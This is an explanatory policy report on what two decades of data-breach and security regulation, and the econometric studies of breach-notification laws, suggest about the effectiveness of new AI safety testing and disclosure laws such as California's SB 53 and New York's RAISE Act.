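# What the record of security regulation predicts about AI safety regulation

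## What security laws require and what AI laws borrow from them

Security regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and industry standards that require organisations to protect the data they hold and to tell others when that protection fails. Its modern form in the United States dates from 2003, when California became the first state to make firms disclose data breaches. Over the next fifteen years, health care, finance and retail came under security rules of their own, followed by the whole European Union.

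Governments have begun to write similar rules for AI. Some are testing mandates, which are legal duties to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to let others do so. Some are disclosure mandates, which are legal duties to publish safety information about a model or to report incidents involving it. Most fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Nobody can yet measure how well these laws work, because the oldest American one has applied for less than a year.

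Researchers have not agreed on whether two decades of security rules reduced breaches or mainly produced documents. If firms met the rules on paper and carried on as before, an AI law with the same clauses may do no better. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), described the earlier studies as conflicting and legal scholars as pessimistic. Two of the pessimists, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argue that the laws have the wrong target because they regulate organisations that suffer breaches but not the companies that write the vulnerable software.

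*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, draws historical lessons from the early internet, consumer products and energy. Security regulation adds a case in which fifty states passed similar laws on different dates, so economists can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

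### The kinds of rule

A data breach is unauthorised access to, or loss of, personal or confidential data that an organisation holds. A large early example is the 2008 breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor. According to Thaw's *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), malicious software on Heartland's network copied transaction data and sent it to an outside hacker, exposing about 130 million card records.

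A breach-notification law requires an organisation to tell affected people, and sometimes a regulator, that a breach has happened. Under California's statute, a business must notify any resident whose unencrypted personal information it knows or reasonably believes an unauthorised person has acquired. The duty begins only after the breach, and the clause does not require the business to protect the data. But a firm that encrypts its data so that a thief cannot read it does not have to notify anyone, and Thaw argues that this exemption works in practice as an instruction to encrypt.

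A security standard is a set of protective measures or procedures that a law, regulator or industry body requires. A rule that names the specific measure is prescriptive, or "directive" in Thaw's terminology. The card industry's standard has many such rules. For example, a shop may not keep a card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment has gone through. An inspector can check this without knowing much else about the shop.

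A management-based rule makes a firm assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The usual example is the federal security rule for health data, which requires a hospital to carry out an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to its electronic patient records and reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. A hospital with no assessment has broken the rule even if nobody attacks it, while one that assessed its risks properly and kept to a sensible plan may have complied even if an intruder gets in.

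Thaw argues that legislatures leave so much to the firm because private companies know more about threats and defences than regulators do. The law therefore involves them in writing the rules as well as in planning. Thaw calls this a deliberate form of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms gain influence over their regulator. Chief information security officers, the executives in charge of data protection, told Thaw how they had taken part in that process for the health rule. The obvious drawback is that a firm that helps to set the standard and then writes its own plan has two chances to make compliance easy.

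Security and AI laws both need a way to show that a firm has complied. One way is an attestation, a firm's own signed statement that it complies. New York's financial regulator requires one every April. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must certify that the firm materially complied during the previous year, or acknowledge in writing that it did not. Another way is an audit, in which someone other than the people who did the work judges whether the firm complies. After thieves took card data from the retailer TJX, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered the company in 2008 to obtain an assessment from an independent professional every two years for twenty years.

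### The regimes that the studies examine

Most of the research concerns six regimes, five of them American.

State breach-notification laws are the most studied security laws. California's took effect in July 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. All require a breached organisation to tell the people whose data it lost, but Kesari points out that they otherwise vary a lot: some also require notice to a state regulator or to the credit agencies, some let victims sue, some cover encrypted data, and some don't require notice when the firm judges the risk of harm to be low.

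Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must comply with HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its security rule, the management-based rule described above, has applied to most of them since April 2005. HITECH, a 2009 law, added a duty to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and the health department publishes a list of every breach that affects 500 people or more.

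The Safeguards Rule covers financial companies outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The FTC has enforced it since 2003 under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, while the banking agencies apply parallel guidelines to banks. At first it required little more than a written security programme suited to the firm's size and risks. Amendments in 2021 added specific measures, including encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

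New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, introduced a cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, in March 2017. Part 500 mixes the approaches by requiring a firm to assess its risks and also to appoint a security chief, adopt listed controls, file the yearly attestation and report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that Visa, Mastercard and the other big card networks issued in 2004. They impose it by contract, through the banks that handle merchants' payments, on any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment each year, and most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

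The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. It requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk. An organisation must report a breach to its national authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless harm to people is unlikely, and must tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. Regulators can fine organisations that fail in these duties up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

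A study of "security regulation" may be about a letter to customers, a contract with a bank or a European fine. These differ enough that a result for one is, by itself, weak evidence about the others.

### From rule to harm

All of these regimes work only if the rule changes what the firm does, the change prevents failures, and fewer failures lead to less harm to people.

A rule that leads a hospital to encrypt its laptops can prevent fraud, because a thief who steals one cannot read the patient records on it. But the rule can fail at any step between the requirement and that result. The hospital may write an encryption policy and never apply it to its older machines. This is paper compliance, which means meeting a rule's paperwork requirements without changing how the work is done. The hospital may also encrypt every laptop and still lose records to an intruder who logs in with a nurse's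 stolen password. Or it may have fewer breaches while its patients suffer as much identity theft as before, because criminals already have their details from somewhere else.

Breach notification can also reduce harm more directly, because people who learn of a breach can freeze their credit files or watch their bank statements and so avoid losses. Kesari distinguishes this effect from the other hope behind these laws, that firms will spend more on security to avoid having to send the letters. A law that worked only by warning people would not change the number of breaches, so a researcher who counted breaches would conclude that it had failed.

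A study may test one link in the chain or several at once. Thaw's article does both. Its interviews with security officers cover how rules affect conduct, and its counts of reported breaches between 2000 and 2010 cover how rules affect failures. Kesari measured identity-theft reports to the FTC, at the end of the chain, without observing what firms did. Findings about one link do not settle the next. Firms may hire more security staff after a law passes without breaches falling, and if identity theft falls, the reason could be better security or better-warned customers.

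An AI testing mandate depends on a similar chain of steps. It helps if a developer runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped, acts on the results, and therefore releases fewer models that cause serious damage. The middle step needs the most scrutiny, because a developer can run every test and publish every result without changing the model.

### The AI laws and bills in December 2026

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine those companies from 2 August 2026.

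California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all developers it covers to report critical incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The act covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose yearly revenue reaches $500 million, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements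 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Registration for the large developers is already open, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), identifies the act's new element as a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and framework duties start a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York may follow with a proposed second act that includes audits by state-licensed auditors, according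 to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

These state laws have an uncertain future. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in April DWT thought California's and New York's could be prime targets. Sentiment in Congress has moved the other way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

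The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original with other members of both parties on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

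Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### What the AI laws took over

Much of this would be familiar to a bank's security chief. In New York, the department that wrote Part 500 will also administer the RAISE Act, with power to make further rules. Both allow 72 hours to report an incident. The table matches the main provisions of security laws with their counterparts in AI laws.

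| Device | In security rules | In AI laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after a failure | State breach laws; 72 hours under GDPR and Part 500 | 15 days under SB 53; 72 hours under the RAISE Act; serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act |
| The firm's own risk plan | HIPAA security rule; Safeguards Rule | Safety frameworks under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act |
| Attestation | Part 500's yearly certificate | Nearest match: the RAISE Act's ban on false statements about following one's own framework |
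| Outside audit | FTC orders; PCI DSS assessments of large merchants | Illinois act from 2028; independent verifiers under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills |
| Measures fixed by someone other than the firm | PCI DSS; the listed controls in Part 500 | Government safety standards under the SAFE AI Act draft |

The state AI laws borrow heavily from the second row. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer decides for itself which capabilities would be dangerous and at what threshold, writes this into a framework, publishes it and must then follow it. This is a management-based rule with a publication requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Thaw gives a similar account of why legislatures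 let firms help write the health and financial rules. If Bailey's argument is sound, the evidence on management-based security rules is the most relevant part of the record for the state laws.

The record of security regulation is much less relevant to the boldest federal clauses, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators. No security regime described here requires a company to get a licence before holding customer data, or places government staff inside the firm to test its systems before use. The bills' drafters will therefore need evidence from industries where a regulator must approve a product before its release.

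## How to tell whether a security law reduced breaches

A breach-notification law changes how many breaches the public hears about as well as how many happen. For this reason, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, did not test these laws by counting breaches before and after them. In the United States, that count went up as the laws spread.

### The reporting effect

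Nobody observes the true number of breaches. A researcher can count only the ones that come to light:

reported breaches = true breaches × share reported

Suppose that 100 breaches happen in a state in one year and 30 of them become public. The state then passes a notification law. Firms improve their security, and only 80 breaches happen the next year. But because firms must now report breaches, the share that becomes public doubles to 60%, so 48 do. The number of public breaches has risen by 60% even though the total number has fallen by 20%.

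The reporting effect is the rise in recorded breaches that comes from a law making firms report them, whatever happens to the true number. A modest reporting effect can hide a real improvement. If breaches fall by 20%, reports fall only if the share of breaches reported rises by less than 25% (because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1), for example from 30% to under 37.5%. In general, if breaches fall by a fraction *d*, reports fall only if the reporting share rises by less than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). For a law that prevents a tenth of breaches, the limit is about 11%.

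Notification laws can greatly increase the share of breaches that are reported. After Australia made breach reporting compulsory in 2018, notifications to its privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), rose by 712%, according to Security Magazine's *A Fourth of Data Breaches Attributed to Human Error*. Breaches are very unlikely to have increased eightfold in a year, so nearly all of that rise must come from increased reporting. Changes in the number of notifications remain hard to interpret even after a scheme is well established. The OAIC received 1,205 notifications in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. That increase could come from more breaches, better detection or more scrupulous reporting by firms.

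### How many breaches stay out of the record

A breach enters the public record only if the firm detects it, tells somebody, and that report is made public. The share of breaches on record is therefore the product of three rates, each of which can change for its own reasons. A firm that buys better monitoring software will find intrusions it used to miss, so better security can raise the number of recorded breaches.

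Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, tried to measure some of the breaches missing from public records. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 listed by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, and compared states with different notification laws, adjusting for the number of organisations in each sector. States whose attorney general published firms' breach notices had 43% more recorded breaches, though the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from 7% to 93% (the 95% confidence interval). States that required firms to notify the credit agencies had 34% more, and states that let firms stay silent if they judged harm unlikely had 21% fewer.

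They then calculated that 1,264 breaches would have been recorded in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had required notice to credit agencies, published its notices and dropped the low-harm exemption. Most of the difference, about 360 breaches or 46% of the recorded total, consists of cases in which a firm had notified somebody but the breach never reached the public record. The low-harm exemption accounts for the rest.

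This estimate assumes that a hospital in one state is as likely to suffer a breach as a hospital in another, so that differences between the laws explain differences between the counts. If the states that publish notices also have more breaches for some other reason, the estimate is too high. On the other hand, it leaves out every breach that a firm failed to detect or illegally concealed. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many breaches go undetected in retail and other general business. That sector had the lowest rate of recorded breaches, a twelfth of the rate in education. But an unusually large share of its breaches came from hacking and few came from accidental disclosure, as one would expect if firms were missing their own mistakes.

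### What else a researcher can measure

Since breach counts are so unreliable, economists have looked for other outcomes. All of them have problems too.

| Outcome | Its attraction | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reported breaches | It is the event that the law targets | It rises when detection, reporting or publication improves |
| Records lost | It gives more weight to serious breaches | Many notices give no figure, and a few giant breaches swamp the rest |
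| Identity-theft complaints | They come from victims, so they don't depend on firms' honesty | Most identity theft has other causes, and a warning letter may prompt complaints |
| Stolen data offered for sale | Criminals advertise it whether or not the firm reports | It misses data that nobody sells, and sellers can repackage old data as new |
| Software patch dates | They show what firms did, before any breach | Patching is one part of security, and a firm may fix only what outsiders can see |

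Measuring breaches by the number of records lost, instead of just counting them, is difficult because only 55% of the entries that Bisogni and colleagues used gave that number. Publishing breach notices also changes which breaches are recorded. In states where firms had to tell neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, the median recorded breach involved 2,929 records, probably because small breaches rarely reach the newspapers. States that published notices had smaller medians. A state that starts publishing notices will therefore seem to have smaller breaches, even if the breaches have not changed.

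Identity-theft complaints to the FTC are the main alternative, and both Kesari and Romanosky and colleagues use them. But thieves can also get personal details from a stolen wallet, the post or a relative. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of 517 Secret Service cases in which about a quarter of the thefts with a known source originated in firms. If that proportion holds generally, a law that prevented a fifth of breach-related thefts would lower total complaints by only 5%. Breach notification letters may also make people more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Romanosky and colleagues allowed for this by counting how often two newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft, and their result held up.

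Patch dates and advertisements for stolen data don't depend on firms' reports or victims' complaints. A patch fixes a known software flaw, and outsiders can often see when a company's server starts running the fixed version. Patch dates can show that firms changed their conduct, but they don't show whether fewer people lost their data.

### The methods, on one invented table

Whatever outcome a study measures, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the law. The figures below are invented identity-theft complaints per 100,000 residents. In this example, a law always lowers complaints by exactly 10 from the year it takes effect, so a sound method should produce an estimate of −10.

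| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from Year 4) | 65 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 71 | 75 |
| State B (law from Year 6) | 45 | 49 | 53 | 57 | 61 | 55 |
| State C (no law) | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| State D (no law) | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

A simple before-and-after comparison fails because it ignores existing trends. State A averaged 69 complaints in the three years before its law and 71 in the three years after, which makes the law look slightly harmful, but complaints were already rising by 4 a year.

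A before-and-after time series takes that trend into account. Extending the trend from State A's first three years gives 77, 81 and 85 for the next three. The actual figures were 67, 71 and 75, which is 10 lower each year. The method works here because nothing else happened in Year 4. If a bank had introduced a better fraud check that year, a researcher using this method would have attributed its effect to the law. Researchers often have to use the method anyway, because a federal or European rule starts everywhere on the same day and leaves no state without it for comparison. Notification delays also blur the starting date. In the 2014 notification letters that Bisogni and colleagues examined, an average of 102 days passed between the breach and the notice, so many of the notices in a law's first few months concern breaches from before it began.

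Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that came under a law with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Suppose that between Year 3 and Year 4, complaints fell by 6 in State A, which had adopted a law, and rose by 4 in State B, which had not. The estimated effect of the law is −6 − 4 = −10. Kesari gives a real example in which complaints per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 between 2006 and 2007 in Colorado, which had adopted a notification law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. The estimated effect is −3.5 − 4.5 = −8, but a single pair of states is not reliable evidence.

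The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. They need not start at the same level. States A and B satisfy the assumption because both were rising by 4 a year. Using State C as the comparison would have given an estimate of −8, and using State D would have given −16. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the law. Passing this check is reassuring but not conclusive, because the groups could still have diverged afterwards even without the law.

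With many states and years, researchers put the same idea into a regression:

complaints in state *s*, year *t* = state effect + year effect + β × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's size. The year effect accounts for events that affected every state at once, such as a national crime wave. The key number is β, the average change associated with having the law.

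American states adopted their laws on different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. This helps because no single year's events can explain the whole result. But once State A has its law, the regression may use State A as a comparison for State B's law in Year 6. In the table, this does not change the answer, which is again −10, since State B's complaints fell by 6 and State A's rose by 4. If State A's law had been getting stronger over time, however, and its complaints had also fallen by 6 in Year 6, State B's law would appear to have had no effect. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), comparisons with states that already had a law carried at least 38% of the weight. Vaaler and Greenwood therefore repeated the analysis of records lost with a newer method that corrects the weighting, but no equivalent existed for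 their breach counts.

Synthetic control compares a state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states, chosen so that the mix matches it before the law. Suppose State B were not available. Neither State C nor State D resembles State A on its own, but a mix of three-quarters C and one-quarter D gives 65, 69 and 73 in the first three years, which matches State A's figures exactly. The same mix gives 77, 81 and 85 afterwards, so the gap is −10 in each year. A computer chooses the weights, so the researcher has less room to pick a comparison that favours a particular result.

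The comparison after a law depends entirely on how closely the mix of states without a law matched the state before it, and with few years of data a good match can be luck. Kesari had only about twenty years of complaints and left out any state with fewer than five years of data before its law, including California, whose law took effect in 2003. The last states to adopt also had to be left out, because no states without a law remained to build a mix from. For the others, the method has to balance a close match for each state against a close match for the average, and some states fit poorly.

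### What goes wrong with real states

In the invented table, a law affects only the state that passes it. Real notification laws depend on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses a Californian's data must comply with California's law. A firm with customers across the country has had a notification duty under that law since July 2003, wherever it is based. If such firms responded by improving security everywhere, states without a law got some of the benefit, and the law partly affected the comparison group.

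If national firms change their practices everywhere when one state's notification law first reaches them, estimates of the laws' effect are pushed towards zero. Suppose that notification laws prevent 10 complaints in State A, and 6 of those are prevented because national firms had already responded to another state's law. State A's own law then prevents only 4 more, and the difference-in-differences estimate is −4. That is a fair estimate of what one more state law adds, but it seriously underestimates what all the laws did together. The problem is smaller for schools, hospitals and state agencies, whose breaches usually affect one state's residents, as Romanosky and colleagues point out. Breach databases make the problem worse by listing a breach under the state where the firm has its headquarters, even though few of the victims may live there.

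States may also pass laws because identity theft is rising. The law can then look useless or harmful if the rise continues, or get credit for a decline that would have happened anyway. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws sooner. The time from filing a bill to its taking effect ranged from about two to thirty months, apparently because of legislative calendars. This is decent evidence about the first wave of laws, up to 2009, but weaker evidence about later amendments, which may well have followed particular scandals.

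Other protections arrived at the same time as breach notification laws. A federal law gave Americans free yearly credit reports, phased in from west to east between December 2004 and September 2005, as the first group of states was following California. Many states also began to let people freeze their credit files. A study that leaves out these protections may attribute their effects to the notification laws.

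Totals of lost records depend on a handful of events. The median breach in the 2014–2015 list involved 2,500 records, while the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the data of 147 million people, equal to about 59,000 median breaches. Whichever state Equifax is assigned to will seem to have had a catastrophic year, with or without a law. Researchers usually take logarithms to reduce the influence of very large breaches, but the figures remain extremely uneven. In Vaaler and Greenwood's data, one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, corresponds to a 125-fold difference in records lost.

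The databases also grew. Vaaler and Greenwood used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit whose records begin in 2005. California had adopted its law two years earlier and eleven other states adopted theirs in 2005, so the data contain no full year from before the law for any of the twelve. Between 2005 and 2019, fourteen states began to publish breach information, which made their breaches easier to collect. Year effects in a regression can't correct for this, because they remove only changes common to all states. Vaaler and Greenwood rightly reran their analysis without breaches reported by attorneys general. Bisogni and colleagues found that the four states whose attorneys general published their breach letters in 2014 accounted for about 40% of that year's recorded breaches but only 14% of the country's firms. The choice of database also matters, since for 2014 the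 Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330.

### Whether the study could have found an effect

A study that reports "no significant effect" may have shown that a law does little, or it may have been too imprecise to tell. The confidence interval shows which. *Information availability and data breaches* (Bisogni, 2020) used a difference-in-differences analysis of fifty states from 2005 to 2017. The interval for reported breaches after a law ranged from 68% to 152% of the earlier level, which is compatible with a fall of about a third, a rise of about a half, or no change. The trends before the laws also weren't parallel, and Bisogni rightly set the method aside.

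A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate would vary by chance. Vaaler and Greenwood's main estimate for the number of breaches has a standard error of 0.117 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.33, or a fall of about 28%. A law that cut recorded breaches by 20% would have gone undetected about half the time. For records lost, the standard error is 0.699, so a law would have had to cut losses by about 86% to have the same 80% chance of detection. These calculations also assume that the share of breaches reported stays the same, but notification laws are intended to change that share.

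The plausible effect on identity theft is even smaller. A researcher needs a standard error below about 2 percentage points to have a good chance of detecting the 5% drop in complaints calculated earlier.

### A checklist for reading a study

1. What did the researcher count, and could the law have changed that count without changing the number of breaches?
2. Does the outcome measure firms' conduct, breaches or harm to people?
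3. Who is in the comparison group, and had the law already reached them through national firms or an earlier statute?
4. Did the two groups move together before the law, and for how many years can the researcher show it?
5. What else changed at about the same time, such as another law, a new source of data or one enormous breach?
6. Does the result survive when the researcher drops a single state, a single year or one of the data sources?
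7. Could the study have detected a plausible effect? Multiply the standard error by 2.8 and ask whether anyone expected the law to do that much. If nobody did, a finding of no effect is weak evidence that the law failed.

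## Did breach-notification laws reduce breaches and identity theft?

Breach-notification laws probably reduced identity theft slightly in the years when most states were adopting them. The broadest study of the states found no change in the number of breaches, while research on individual firms has found a fall, although the estimates differ less than these conclusions do.

### Identity theft from 2002 to 2009

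Romanosky and colleagues changed their conclusion as they gathered more data. In a 2008 draft covering 2002 to 2006, they found no statistically significant effect. Twenty-eight states had a law by the end of that period, but 19 of them had adopted it in 2006, which left little time for an effect to show. They also suspected that breaches caused too few identity thefts for a change to be detectable among thefts with more common causes, such as a lost or stolen wallet.

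A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues used data to the end of 2009, when 45 states had a law. They obtained monthly identity-theft complaints from the FTC under the Freedom of Information Act and grouped them by state and half-year, for 800 observations (50 states over 16 half-years). Their difference-in-differences regression controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, credit-freeze laws and free credit reports. They estimated that complaints fell by 5.7% after a state adopted a law (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). In the version published in 2011, the estimate was 6.1%.

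The 5.7% reduction comes from a regression that predicts the logarithm of total complaints, and other versions give smaller, less certain reductions. When Romanosky and colleagues used complaints per 100,000 residents instead, the reduction was 4.1% and significant only at the 10% level. Without the control variables it was about 3%, and chance could easily explain it. They prefer the logarithmic version because it fits the data better, but measures of fit aren't comparable between different outcomes. A better reason is that a law is more likely to change complaints by a similar percentage everywhere than by a similar number per resident.

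They also reran the analysis leaving out one state or one year at a time, and the finding held up. The result usually weakened most when they dropped Alabama, Mississippi or New Mexico, three of the five states that still had no law in 2009, so the estimate relies on a small and unusual comparison group. In the less urban states, the laws made almost no difference to complaints (a fall of 0.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 points). In the more urban states, complaints fell by about 9 points more than that.

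Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but their regression covers all identity-theft complaints, so the fall is 5.7% of the total. If breaches at firms cause about a quarter of identity theft, as in the Secret Service cases they cite, the laws must have prevented about a fifth of breach-related theft. That is a large effect for notification letters alone, because many people don't act on them. In one survey they cite, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices, and after the 2005 breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. The estimate is easier to believe if firms also improved their security, or if breaches cause more identity theft than victims realise. More than half of the victims in the same survey did not know how the thief had got their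 details.

Romanosky and colleagues estimate that breach-notification laws save about $87 million a year, with an interval from $25 million to $150 million. They multiply some 13,600 avoided complaints by the average theft of $6,383, which leaves out victims who never complained to the FTC. A survey put the number of American victims in 2005 at 8.9 million, about 36 times the number of complaints that year. Nobody knows whether unreported thefts fell in the same proportion.

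### A null result on breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood measured the number of breaches, which Romanosky and colleagues had avoided doing. Using data for every state and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 (765 state-years), they tested whether recorded breaches or lost records changed once a law was in force. They found no significant change in either, even for laws that let victims sue. They call these results "precisely estimated nulls". A null result is precise if its confidence interval rules out every effect large enough to matter, which readers can check from the published estimates and standard errors.

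The estimates are on a logarithmic scale. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted to percentages by raising *e* to each end and subtracting 1.

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval, as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded breaches, any law | −0.039 | 0.117 | −24% to +21% |
| Records lost, any law | 0.147 | 0.699 | −71% to +356% |
| Recorded breaches, laws that let victims sue | 0.116 | 0.341 | −42% to +119% |
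| Records lost, laws that let victims sue | 0.727 | 0.968 | −69% to about +1,280% |

The first row makes it unlikely that the laws cut recorded breaches by a third, but they could have cut them by a fifth, which most legislators would consider a success. The second row provides almost no information, because the laws could have prevented two-thirds of the losses or quadrupled them.

Vaaler and Greenwood count such results as precise because they followed a convention from research on equivalence testing, which treats an effect as too small to matter if it is under 36% of the outcome's standard deviation. The logarithm of records lost has a standard deviation of 4.83, so their threshold is 1.74, or a factor of 5.7 on the original scale. By that standard, a law that cut the number of records lost by 82% would have no meaningful effect. The interval for all laws fits inside the threshold, but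 only because the threshold is so lenient. The interval for laws that let victims sue runs up to 2.62 and doesn't fit. They still count that result as a precise null because they compared only the estimate with the threshold.

The test for the number of breaches has a more basic fault, which is that it compares quantities in different units. The threshold is 6.75 breaches, or 36% of the standard deviation of 18.75, but the coefficient of −0.039 is on a logarithmic scale. Vaaler and Greenwood describe the coefficient as a change in the absolute count, but they used Poisson regression, which gives logarithmic coefficients. Their results for identity theft show that the logarithmic reading must be right. The same method gives −0.055 there, and a change of a twentieth of one complaint would be absurdly small when a state has thousands a year. On the logarithmic scale, 6.75 is a factor of about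 850, so any plausible effect of a law would fall below the threshold. The threshold would be generous even if both figures were counts. The database held a little over 9,000 breaches, roughly a dozen per state-year, so a law that prevented half of an average state's breaches would still fall below it.

The reporting effect makes the first row even harder to interpret. Vaaler and Greenwood consider whether a rise in reporting hid a fall in breaches, and dismiss the possibility because the two would have to cancel out precisely. But the interval is 45 points wide, so they would only have to cancel out approximately. If the laws raised the share of breaches that were recorded by 20%, Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate of −3.9% would mean that true breaches fell by about 20%. A 2017 working paper by Nieuwesteeg, which they cite, used the same database for 2005 to 2012 and found that the laws significantly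 increased the number of notifications, which is at least a sign that reporting was changing.

Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis on many subsets of the data. They separated hacking from employee error and health care from other industries. They also excluded S&P 500 companies, on the theory that smaller firms would react to their own state's law. None of these analyses found a statistically significant effect. The checks help address particular objections, such as that a few national firms drive the result. But they reuse the same breaches and are at best about as precise as the main estimates, so even together they don't give a firm answer.

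The closest thing to an effect in these checks is an increase in records lost through internal causes such as employee error. These losses were nearly three times as high after a law, with an interval from a 6% decrease to an almost 800% increase. Firms could probably hide a lost laptop more easily than a hack, so increased reporting after a law would produce this kind of rise. But with so many estimates, one or two this large would also be expected by chance.

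### Did the early fall in identity theft disappear?

Vaaler and Greenwood also looked at identity-theft complaints. Using only data from 2005–2010, they reproduced the earlier finding, with complaints falling by about 5%. When they extended the period to 2019, the effect was no longer significant. They conclude that the laws have done little to reduce the misuse of data in the longer term.

| Study | Period | Change in complaints | 95% interval |
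|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, later draft | 2002–2009 | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2010 | −5.1% | −8.9% to −1.1% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | −3.1% | −8.2% to +2.4% |
| Kesari, basic notice | 2000–2020 | −5.6% | None in the summary of results |

The estimate for the longer period is smaller, but its confidence interval comfortably includes the earlier 5%, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the effect changed. In the year-by-year estimates, complaints were about 3% lower than expected in the first year after adoption, about 7% lower in the fifth, and about 9% lower in the tenth. The estimated fall grew, but it lost significance because the standard error grew about sixfold, and the interval for the tenth year runs from −30% to +17%.

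The error grows because the laws spread to every state. Estimating a law's effect after ten years requires comparison states that went ten years without one. Only a handful did, and by 2018 every state had a law, so adding more years of data reveals little about the long-run effect. The steady growth in the estimates doesn't show that the laws became more effective, because early adopters may have been diverging from other states for unrelated reasons, and that gap would also widen every year.

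The same pattern appears in the lagged results of Romanosky and colleagues. They found a significant fall of 3.1% a year after adoption and no significant effect at 18 months, and they suggest that people briefly took more care and then started ignoring the letters. But the estimate at 18 months was still a fall of 2.4%, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, so this is very weak evidence that the benefit wore off.

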